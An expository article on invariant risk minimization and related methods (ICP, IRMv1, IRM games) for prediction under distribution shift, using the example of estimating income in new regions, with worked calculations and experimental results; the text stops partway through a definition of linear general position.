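# Invariant risk minimization and its use for socio-demographic prediction in new places

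## Why predictors fail in new places, and the idea of invariance

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a prediction model on data from several sources, such as several states or countries, so that the model relies only on relations that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a remedy for models that do well on data like their training data but badly elsewhere. Moving a model to a new place is a common cause of this problem. Suppose a statistics office has surveys from a few regions that record each household's schooling, occupation, hours of work, rent and income. It fits a model to predict income from the other variables, then uses it in another region where it has the same data except income. If the new region is similar to the old ones, the estimates will be about as good as before. If not, they may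 be much worse, and the office can't check them because it has no income data from the new region.

The loss of accuracy from such a move varies widely. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and measured the *shift gap* on each, which is accuracy in the new environment minus accuracy on new cases from the training environments. For a well-tuned tree-based model, the gap across geographic regions was −1.25 percentage points for predicting whether an employed adult earns at least 56,000 dollars, −2.39 for receipt of food stamps and −2.58 for voting in a US presidential election. The gap was −34.49 points for predicting whether a pupil at a new school will answer the next question correctly. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so the benchmark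 leaves out cases in which a move does not reduce accuracy. *Retiring Adult* (2021) contains another version of the income task, called ACSIncome, along with experiments on geographic shift.

### Environments and kinds of shift

Each region in the income example is an *environment*, one of several data sources that record the same variables under different conditions. Benchmarks use the term *domain* for the same thing. Years, schools and hospitals can also be environments.

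The usual way to train the model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means pooling the households from all the training regions and choosing the model with the smallest average error. "Risk" means expected error in statistics. Many models first compute features from the raw columns, such as a household's total hours of work, and then a last layer turns those features into a prediction. The features together make up the *representation*. The last layer is called the *classifier* in IRM papers, even when it predicts a number such as income.

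The region where the office uses the model can differ in three ways from the regions where it trained the model. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x). For example, the new region may have more pensioners or fewer graduates. *Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y). One household in ten may receive food stamps in one state, and one in five in another. *Concept shift*, or Y|X shift, is a change in the expected outcome for the same inputs, p(y|x). A nurse with the same training and hours may earn more in one state than in another. Gardner and colleagues note that real shifts almost always mix all three in unknown proportions.

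Concept shift, a change in p(y|x), matters most here. If only the mix of households changes, the best estimate for any given household stays the same, and a flexible model with enough data on every type of household should still predict well. If p(y|x) changes, the rule learned in the old places is wrong in the new one, and more data from the old places will not fix it.

### Causes, effects and interventions

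One explanation of why p(y|x) changes between places is that some features are effects of the outcome rather than causes of it. Schooling affects income, and income affects rent, since richer households rent more expensive homes. Schooling is therefore a *causal parent* of income, meaning a direct cause, while rent is an *anti-causal feature*, meaning an effect of the outcome. Both predict income well. But the rent that goes with a given income depends on the local housing market, so a model that learns to infer income from rent in cheap regions will overestimate incomes in an expensive city. The relation between rent and income is a *spurious correlation*, meaning one that changes from environment to environment. Such a correlation may be real and strong in every region, even though its size varies. A feature that is not an effect of income can also be spuriously correlated with it if an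 unrecorded third factor affects both.

A *structural equation model* represents such a story as a list of equations, one per variable. Each equation sets its variable to a function of the variable's causal parents plus random noise. We can generate a household by drawing its schooling, then computing income from schooling and rent from income. An *intervention* replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. Rent control, for instance, replaces the equation for rent. Every intervention produces a new distribution of data, so we can think of regions as the same model under different interventions.

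Arjovsky and colleagues allow only valid interventions, meaning those that create no causal loops, leave the expected outcome given its causal parents unchanged, and keep the variance of the outcome given those parents within a finite range. Rent control is valid as long as it does not feed back into earnings. A minimum-wage law that raises pay at the same level of schooling is not valid, because it changes how income depends on its causes. Validity is a demanding condition for social data, because a year of schooling may well pay more in one region than in another, and then even the causal relation is not invariant.

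With these pieces in place, the goal has a definition. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ for every environment that valid interventions could produce, including those nobody has observed. The aim is to make the *worst-environment risk* small:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, is frank about the weak points of this choice. One region with very noisy incomes can dominate the maximum, so that it hides differences between predictors everywhere else. And the worst case may not be what the user cares about. If the new environments come from the same population of environments as the training ones, if average error is what counts, and if the user knows nothing else about the problem,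 then Arjovsky regards ERM as essentially the best available method. An office with data from forty states that wants estimates for the other ten may be fairly close to that situation.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables to show how ordinary training goes wrong:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

Here $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean zero. The first two have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1.

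We can read $X_1$ as schooling, $Y$ as income and $X_2$ as rent, each measured as a deviation from its average. The two training environments differ only in the variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

Take a regression of $Y$ on both variables. Within one environment, $X_1$ is an estimate of $Y$ with error variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is an estimate with error variance 1. The best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, which gives

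$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

The weights are therefore 0.091 and 0.909 in the first environment, and 0.048 and 0.952 in the second. The weight in a regression on $X_2$ alone also changes, from 0.952 to 0.976. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both environments, as it would for any other value of $\sigma^2$. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives intermediate weights of 0.0625 and 0.9375.

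The mean squared errors of the two rules follow from the equations:

| Environment | Rule with $X_1$ alone | ERM rule with both variables |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $\sigma^2$ = 10 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Training, $\sigma^2$ = 20 | 20 | 0.96 |
| New, $\sigma^2$ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| New, $\sigma^2$ = 10, $X_2$ always 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| New, $\sigma^2$ = 10, $X_2$ always 1,000,000 | 10 | about 880 billion |

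On the training data, the ERM rule's error is lower than the $X_1$ rule's by a factor of ten or twenty, so anyone who looked only at average error would keep it. The only warning is the small drift in its weights. But in a quieter environment its error is almost nine times that of the $X_1$ rule, and its error has no upper limit once something disturbs $X_2$. The $X_1$ rule ignores $X_2, so changes to $X_2$ don't affect it. It is the only rule here with a finite worst-environment risk, because any nonzero weight on $X_2$ lets an extreme value of $X_2$ ruin the prediction, and any weight on $X_1$ other than 1 does the same when $X_1$ is extreme.

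Two other common methods fail on this example. Robust training minimises the largest error over the training environments, which is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of their errors, so the resulting predictor still relies mostly on $X_2$. Methods that look for features with the same distribution everywhere fail because the distribution of $X_1$, the variable the predictor should use, differs between the environments.

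The example favours invariance, though, because it uses a rent of a million standard units, which does not occur. Over a realistic range of regions, the ERM rule might predict much better. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the point with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because its reliability varies. That is the safest choice if the match disappears altogether, but it may lose accuracy wherever the match still holds more than half the time. Likewise, the office would want to use rent in a region whose housing market resembles those in the training data.

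Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, worked out part of this trade-off. While earlier methods often assumed that p(y|x) stays the same when x includes all the features, they assumed this only for some subset of the features. They proved for linear models that predicting from that subset alone is optimal in the worst case. They also compared its average performance with that of pooling, in a setting with one anti-causal feature whose link to the outcome varies at random from place to place. If the link is as often negative as positive, the invariant subset also predicts better on average. If the link usually points one way, as with rent and income, the subset predicts better on average only when the link varies enough between places. These results also require the subset to remain invariant in the new place. Tests on the training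 data can show whether it is invariant across the training environments, but cannot establish that it will be in a new one.

### Invariant causal prediction and its limits

All this assumes that somebody knows which features are stable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, devised a way to look for them without a causal graph. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), regresses the outcome on every subset of the variables and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same across environments. The faster of its two versions fits one regression per subset to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the errors between environments. ICP then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

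Taking only the common variables limits the risk of naming a false cause. If no intervention acts on the outcome itself, the true set of causal parents is invariant and so passes a test at level α with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the variables common to all passing subsets must lie inside it, so the chance of naming even one false cause is at most α. However, this rule makes ICP cautious, and it may return nothing. With only one environment, or several that hardly differ, so many subsets pass that they may have no variable in common.

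Peters and colleagues used ICP on data from 4,739 US pupils at about 1,100 high schools to find which of 13 attributes lead to a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to a four-year college, 10 miles, assuming that distance has no direct effect on the outcome. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. The estimated effect was positive for the pupil's test score and negative for having a father without a college degree. Both results are plausible, but there was no ground truth to check them against, and the researchers did not test whether a model built on these variables predicts better for pupils elsewhere. The evidence is firmer for yeast, where the environments came from actual gene deletions. Experiments could check eight of the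 effects ICP found, and six were right, compared with a 9.2% success rate for guessing.

ICP's limits led to IRM. Its main results are for linear models, although Peters and colleagues sketch extensions to logistic and nonlinear regression. It also requires the errors to have exactly the same distribution in every environment. In the worked example, the variance of income given schooling is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP would reject $X_1$, the correct answer. Arjovsky argues more generally that even a slightly wrong model can leave ICP with no useful predictor.

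The number of subsets to search also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Thirteen attributes give 8,192 subsets, but thirty, a modest number for a census extract, give over a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes or screening the variables first, and for the yeast data they cut thousands of genes to ten candidates per target. But it seems that no shortcut can work in general. Gu and colleagues proved that merely deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models and two environments, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Their theorem concerns subsets of observed variables, so it does not directly rule out methods that search for something else.

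ICP searches over subsets of columns, so each column has to mean something. Pixels don't meet this requirement. No fixed set of them causes a photograph to show a cow, since the cow may stand anywhere in the frame. This matters less for a census table, whose columns already measure things like schooling and hours of work, than for a satellite image used to try to estimate poverty. Arjovsky and colleagues mainly wanted to replace the search over subsets, so IRM tries to learn a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment.

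## The IRM objective and how to train it

In the formulas below, $\Phi$ is the representation and $w$ is the classifier. The complete predictor is $w \circ \Phi$, which applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues say that a representation *elicits an invariant predictor* when a single classifier on top of it has the lowest possible error in every environment. With such a representation, the statistics office would get the same last layer if it fitted that layer separately to each region's data.

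### The two-level problem

A representation should also predict well, so the IRM objective combines both requirements:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, and the sum of the risks is the ordinary training error. The constraint excludes any pair of $\Phi$ and $w$ for which some environment has a better classifier than $w$.

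For squared error, and for cross-entropy (the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes), the best classifier is the average outcome among cases with the same features. The constraint is therefore equivalent to a condition on averages. A representation elicits an invariant predictor exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. If schooling is the only feature, this means that households with twelve years of schooling have the same average income in every region. Their incomes can be more spread out in one region than in another, because only the averages have to match. That is why IRM can accept $X_1$ in the worked example, while ICP cannot.

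The condition does not apply to feature values that occur in only one environment. If everyone in one region has more schooling than anyone in another, the regions share no level of schooling at which to compare averages. Arjovsky notes that a method can then match the two regions' classifiers only by assuming something about their form, for example that both are linear and continue unchanged beyond the data.

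The constraint alone does not single out a good predictor. In the worked example, a representation that discards everything also satisfies it, since income has mean zero in both environments and the best constant prediction is therefore zero in both. The objective includes the training error to choose among the representations that satisfy the constraint. Arjovsky also proved that the constraint and low training error together limit the loss in a new environment. Suppose the loss never exceeds $C$, the expected training loss is at most $\delta_1$ at every feature value, and the distribution of the outcome given the features differs by at most $\delta_2$ between any two possible environments. Then the expected loss in a new environment is at most $\delta_1 + C\delta_2$. However, nobody can measure $\delta_2$, because it covers environments without any data.

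### From the constraint to a penalty

Solving the problem as written takes a lot of computation, because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Checking one candidate representation means fitting the best classifier in every environment, and training a neural network involves thousands of candidates. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a simpler objective, IRMv1, in several steps.

They began by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

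$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big]$$

The function $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$. The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ sets how much invariance matters relative to training error. Training by gradient descent requires $D$ to change smoothly with $\Phi$ and $w$.

With a linear classifier and squared error, the best classifier in each environment has a formula, the familiar one for least squares:

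$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big]$$

The squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$ is an obvious but bad choice for $D$, as the worked example shows. Suppose the representation keeps $X_1$ unchanged and multiplies $X_2$ by a number $c$, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction is $X_1$. Unless $c$ is zero, the representation still contains $X_2$, and a classifier that used it would do better. The penalty should therefore be zero at $c = 0$ and shrink smoothly as $c$ approaches zero.

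The distance instead grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best classifier puts a weight of 0.091 on $X_1$ and $0.909/c$ on the shrunken $X_2$, because a smaller feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The squared distance is $0.826\,(1 + 1/c^2)$ when $c$ is not zero, but it is zero when $c = 0$. Gradient descent would therefore move $c$ away from zero, the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularization of the least-squares fit did not solve the problem.

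The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and they removed it by going back to the *normal equations*, which the best least-squares classifier must satisfy. The new penalty measures by how much $w$ violates them:

$$D_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big] w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big] \Big\|^2$$

It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$, and in the example it equals $100c^2$:

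| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could still bring its penalty close to zero without becoming any more invariant, by multiplying the representation by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by the same number. The predictions and the training error would stay the same, but $D_{lin}$ would be multiplied by $\gamma^2$. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the classifier $w$ in advance and trained only the representation. In principle, this does not limit the model, because a flexible representation can absorb any rescaling or recombination of its features that the classifier would otherwise have made.

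The fixed classifier can even be a single number. Consider a linear predictor with coefficients $v$, so that the prediction is $v^\top x$. For convex, differentiable losses, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that $v$ is the product of some representation and a classifier optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

In words, multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor slightly above or below 1 does not reduce the error in any environment. So it is enough to let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, multiply it by a dummy classifier $w = 1$, and check whether 1 is the best multiplier in every environment.

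For squared error, write $f$ for the prediction. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(Y - wf)^2]$ at $w = 1$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)]$, and its square is $D_{lin}$ times four. The penalty is thus a squared gradient, and a gradient exists for other losses too. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

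For a yes-or-no outcome, $\Phi$ outputs a score $z$ that a logistic function converts into a probability $p$. The gradient in each environment is the average of $z(p - Y)$. It is zero when scaling all the scores up or down, which moves the probabilities away from or toward 0.5, would not reduce the loss in that environment. If there are several outputs, the same $w$ multiplies them all.

A zero gradient guarantees that $w$ is optimal only if the risk is convex in $w$. Squared error and cross-entropy meet this condition with a linear classifier. Arjovsky warns in the thesis that with a nonlinear classifier, a zero gradient may mark only a saddle point, where the error can still fall in some directions. How to enforce invariance for nonlinear classifiers was an open problem in 2019. Testing only a common multiplier is also a much weaker check than the original constraint, and some predictors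 that are not invariant can pass it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) shows that the squared gradient matches a form of *total variation*, a measure, common in image denoising, of how much a function changes. The paper proposes using the gradient's absolute size instead of its square. Such penalties tend to produce functions that are flat except for a few sharp steps, and the paper argues that a flat risk is less sensitive to a change of environment.

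### The penalty in the worked example

The worked example is small enough to calculate everything. For a rule that predicts $aX_1 + bX_2$, half the gradient in an environment with noise variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2 - (a+b) + b^2 - b\big] + b^2$$

The pooled rule from ERM has $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$. Its gradient is 0.586 in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.586 in the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so its two penalties add up to 0.687. Its total risk is 1.875. The invariant rule, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has a total risk of 30 and no penalty. The invariant rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $1.875 + 0.687\lambda > 30$, which requires $\lambda$ above about 41.

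The penalty detects that the pooled rule's predictions are scaled wrongly in each environment, and the signs of the gradients show the direction. The rule would do slightly better with all its predictions shrunk by 1.5% in the first environment and stretched by 0.8% in the second. These discrepancies are tiny for a rule that fails so badly elsewhere, and with only a few hundred households per environment, sampling noise could easily hide them.

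Only the invariant rule and the rule that always predicts zero have no penalty. The bracket in the formula is the same for both environments, so the expression can be zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero. With $b = 0$, the bracket becomes $a^2 - a$, which is zero only when $a = 1$ (the invariant rule) or $a = 0$ (the zero rule). The zero rule has a total risk of 60, twice that of the invariant rule, so minimizing training error favors the invariant rule.

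It helps here that there are as many environments as coefficients, two of each, because each environment contributes one equation. With thirty coefficients and two environments, the rules with zero penalty would generally form a 28-dimensional set.

The threshold of 41 is also less decisive than it looks, because IRMv1 can settle on any values of $a$ and $b$, including ones between the two rules. Minimising the objective over both weights gives:

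| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Total risk | Total penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 1.875 | 0.687 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.115 | 23.8 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 | 0.0000004 |
| No upper limit | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 41$ the best rule still relies heavily on $X_2$. As $\lambda$ increases further, the weight $b$ on $X_2$ falls only as $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so halving $b$ takes a $\lambda$ about eight times as large. This is because a small $b$ lowers the risk roughly in proportion to $b$, while the penalty rises only with $b^4$.

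Every finite $\lambda$ leaves some weight on $X_2$, so every finite $\lambda$ fails by the standard of worst-environment risk. In less extreme environments, this weight hardly matters. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $X_2$ fixed at zero, the rule for $\lambda = 10{,}000$ has an error of 10.005, compared with 10 for the invariant rule and 18.8 for ERM.

### Training step by step

IRMv1 needs little beyond an ordinary training program, except that every case must carry a label for its environment. One training step goes as follows:

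1. Draw a batch of cases from each environment, and keep the batches separate.
2. Run the model on each batch and multiply its outputs by a dummy variable $w$, which is always 1.
3. Compute the loss for every case, and average within each environment to get that environment's error.
4. Split each environment's batch at random into two halves. In each half, take the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$.
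5. Multiply the two derivatives. The product is the estimate of that environment's penalty.
6. Add up the errors, add $\lambda$ times the sum of the penalties, and update the model's parameters. Leave $w$ at 1.

The fourth and fifth steps use two halves of the batch because squaring the derivative from the whole batch would give too large a value on average. The batch derivative is a noisy estimate, and the expected square of a noisy estimate is the true square plus the variance of the noise. Two independent halves have independent noise, so the product of their derivatives equals the true square on average, although it can be negative in any one training step.

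In the worked example, with batches of 100 households per environment, simple squaring would give the pooled rule an expected penalty of about 2.9 and the invariant rule about 20, because the invariant rule's larger errors make its gradient noisier. Training would then push the model away from the invariant rule. Simple squaring would give the invariant rule the lower expected penalty only with batches of more than about 2,600 households.

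Arjovsky and colleagues published a short demonstration program that uses this estimate. It generates 10,000 cases in each of two environments and takes 50,000 steps of gradient descent. It multiplies the error by 0.00001 instead of multiplying the penalty by a large number. This is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$ but keeps the updates from becoming too large.

Several practical problems arise in training. At the start, a neural network's outputs are typically close to zero, and shrinking them further can reduce the penalty, so a large $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the useless rule of always outputting zero. In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction of the image experiment from 2019, too heavy a penalty led to a constant output and 50% accuracy. To prevent this, the reproduction begins with what is effectively ERM and adds the penalty later.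 The original code applies no penalty for some iterations and then the full penalty for the rest. Even with a delayed penalty, the reproduction's results varied with the random seed. The objective is not convex even for linear models, so the starting parameters can affect the final model.

A different problem is that overfitting makes the penalty disappear. If a model reproduces every training outcome exactly, all its errors are zero, and so is the gradient in every environment, no matter which features the model uses. Lin (2022) showed in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM then reduces to ERM. In Lin's experiments, slightly enlarging the model or reducing the training data made IRM methods much worse. Lin proposed computing the penalty from a distribution over plausible classifiers instead of a single one. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation* also starts from evidence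 that IRMv1 can miss its optimum in practice, and it addresses three limitations in how researchers train and evaluate IRM methods.

No default value of $\lambda$ works across problems. For squared error, the right value even depends on the units of the outcome. If the numbers in the worked example were all ten times as large, the risks would be 100 times as large and the penalties 10,000 times, so the threshold of 41 would become 0.41. An office that predicts income should therefore standardise income before using a value of $\lambda$ from elsewhere.

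A larger $\lambda$ is not always better. If the outcome depends on the square of a feature and the model is linear, the only invariant linear rule may be to predict zero, even when the feature causes the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to lower $\lambda$ when a model is too simple for its task, which moves the model back towards ERM. It is harder to decide which data to validate on when none come from the new place.

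### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on two kinds of artificial data. The first extended the worked example to ten causal variables and ten anti-causal ones. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight set-ups:

- A hidden common cause affected all the variables, or there was none.
- The model received the variables themselves, or only scrambled mixtures of them.
- The noise in the outcome differed between environments, or the noise in the anti-causal variables did.

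Each experiment had three training environments, with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5, and 1,000 samples from each. The researchers also used the environment with noise level 5 to choose $\lambda$. Because they generated the data, they knew the true coefficients. They measured the squared error in the coefficients on the causal variables and the size of the coefficients on the anti-causal variables, which should be zero.

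IRM's estimates were closest to the true coefficients in all eight set-ups, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP is conservative and rejected most variables, so its errors were small on the anti-causal variables and large on the causal ones. The results for scrambled variables matter most for IRM's original purpose, because no subset of the observed columns is then invariant and a search over subsets cannot succeed. But the experiment measured how well each method recovers coefficients when an invariant linear relation exists by construction, and an office with survey data would not know whether one exists.

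The second experiment, *Colored MNIST*, became the standard demonstration of IRM. It uses MNIST, a well-known collection of images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Arjovsky and colleagues built the data in three steps:

1. They gave each image the label 0 if its digit was between 0 and 4, and 1 if it was between 5 and 9.
2. They flipped the label at random in 25% of cases. A model that recognises every digit perfectly therefore gets only 75% right.
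3. They coloured the image red or green to match the final label, except in a certain share of cases. That share was 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Colour is thus the better guide in training, where it is right 85% of the time on average, and a terrible one at test, where it is right 10% of the time. The shape of the digit is equally informative everywhere. These were the average accuracies over ten runs, with two theoretical rules for comparison:

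| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect use of colour alone | 85% | 10% |

ERM behaved almost like the colour rule. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the highest expected accuracy for any rule on new images from the same two environments, so it must have memorised some of the training labels. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher, although no one had specified that colour was the problem.

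The IRM model did not become fully invariant, however. An invariant rule would be equally accurate in all three environments, but IRM's accuracy fell 3.9 points from training to test, where it was 6.1 points below that of a model without access to colour. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of a high digit against the model's score, the curves for the three environments were closer together than for ERM but still separated at extreme scores. They suspect that there were too few extreme scores to estimate the small differences there.

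The arithmetic of the worked example also applies to these images. The ideal ERM rule, which combines colour and shape, has a total cross-entropy of 0.709 over the two training environments and a penalty of 0.0067. The ideal shape rule has a cross-entropy of 1.125 and no penalty, so its IRMv1 objective is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. As before, $\lambda$ must be large because the ERM rule's penalty is small compared with its advantage in cross-entropy.

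Two training environments were enough here. Arjovsky later proved that, in a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST, a representation that satisfies the full condition on averages must discard colour for almost any two colour error rates. The proof does not cover the weaker multiplier test in IRMv1.

Colored MNIST is limited evidence about predicting income in a new region, because its design favours IRM in at least two ways. The test environment reverses the link between colour and label, which would be like a region where richer households pay less rent. If colour instead disagreed with the label in fewer than 25% of test images, the colour rule would beat even the perfect shape rule. The mix of digits and the share of each label are also the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, methods that match the distribution of features within each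 outcome group could solve the task equally well. Real regions usually differ in both respects, which would hurt those methods more than IRM, but Colored MNIST does not test this.

### A reformulation as a game

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment while looking for a better way to solve the two-level problem. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) gave each environment its own classifier and made every prediction with the average of all the classifiers. Training updates one classifier at a time to reduce the average's error in that classifier's environment. It reaches equilibrium when changing any single classifier would not reduce the error in its environment.

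They proved that these equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. The idea behind the proof is that if another classifier were better for one environment, that environment could change its contribution to make the average equal that classifier, so the process would not be in equilibrium. Unlike the guarantee for the gradient penalty, this result covers many nonlinear classifiers.

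They compared two versions of the game with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and three similar data sets. One version learned a representation and the other used the raw inputs. The figures are test accuracies over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Data set | IRMv1 | Game, raw inputs | Game, learned representation | ERM without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6% | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% | 71.4% |
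| Colored Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 55.3 ± 12.4% | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 74.7% |
| Colored Desprites (simple shapes) | 51.8 ± 6.0% | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 67.0% |
| Fashion MNIST with patches of noise | 63.9 ± 11.0% | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% | 74.7% |

IRMv1's average accuracy on Colored MNIST was about four points below the original result, and its standard deviation was almost four times as large, so a single trained model could do much better or worse than the average. The game was usually more consistent, but it was clearly more accurate only on the clothing images. No method did much better than guessing on the simple shapes.

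A weakness of the game is that its training swings between a state with high training accuracy, in which the model relies on colour, and one with lower accuracy, in which it hardly does. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This works when one already knows that the extra training accuracy comes from a spurious feature. With income data, a drop in training accuracy could just as well mean that the model has lost something useful.

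## Conditions under which IRM finds the invariant predictor

A representation can satisfy the IRM constraint in every training region and still fail in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues treat the problem in two steps. First, if a representation elicits an invariant predictor in all environments, including unobserved ones, then low training error implies low error in all of them. The second, harder step is to show that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across the rest. Several theorems address this step, but they assume that the ideal two-level objective is solved exactly with unlimited data, so IRMv1 may do worse on a real survey than these results imply.

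### What has to stay the same

"Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) covers only environments that valid interventions can produce, so the expected outcome given its causal parents must be the same in all of them. Across these environments, a predictor with any one of the following properties has all three: it is invariant, its highest risk in any environment is as low as possible, and it predicts the expected outcome from the causal parents alone.

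The main guarantee, Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper, does not need a causal graph. It assumes that the data in each environment $e$ have the form

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

Here $Z_1$ contains the stable variables, such as schooling and hours of work, and their coefficients $\gamma$ are the same everywhere. $Z_2$ contains everything else, such as rent, and may depend on $Z_1$ and the noise $\epsilon$ in any way. The model receives only $X$, a list of $d$ inputs that are linear combinations of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, given by the matrix $S$. The noise must have mean zero and be independent of $Z_1$. There must also be a matrix $\tilde{S}$ that recovers $Z_1$ from linear combinations of the inputs.

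Survey data can violate both requirements. If family background affects both schooling and income but the survey doesn't record it, it becomes part of the noise, which is then no longer independent of schooling. If the survey records only the total of working and commuting hours, it may be impossible to recover the working hours from any combination of columns. When a requirement is violated, the guarantee no longer applies, though IRM may still do well, as it did in the 2019 simulations with a hidden common cause.

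### Linear general position

The environments must also differ enough from each other. To see how much is enough, write $v^* = \tilde{S}^\top \gamma$ for the correct coefficients on the inputs and $v$ for some wrong ones. Half the gradient of the squared error in environment $e$ is then

$$q^e = \mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e \epsilon^e\big]$$

This vector points in the direction in which changing the coefficients would change the error fastest. A linear representation of rank $r$ keeps $r$ directions of the input space and discards $d - r$. It can elicit the wrong coefficients $v$ in every training environment only if all the vectors $q^e$ lie among the discarded directions. Otherwise, a different classifier would have a lower error in at least one of those environments.

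Training environments are in *linear general position* of degree $r$ if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them and, for every wrong $v$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\{q^e : e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}\} > d - r$$

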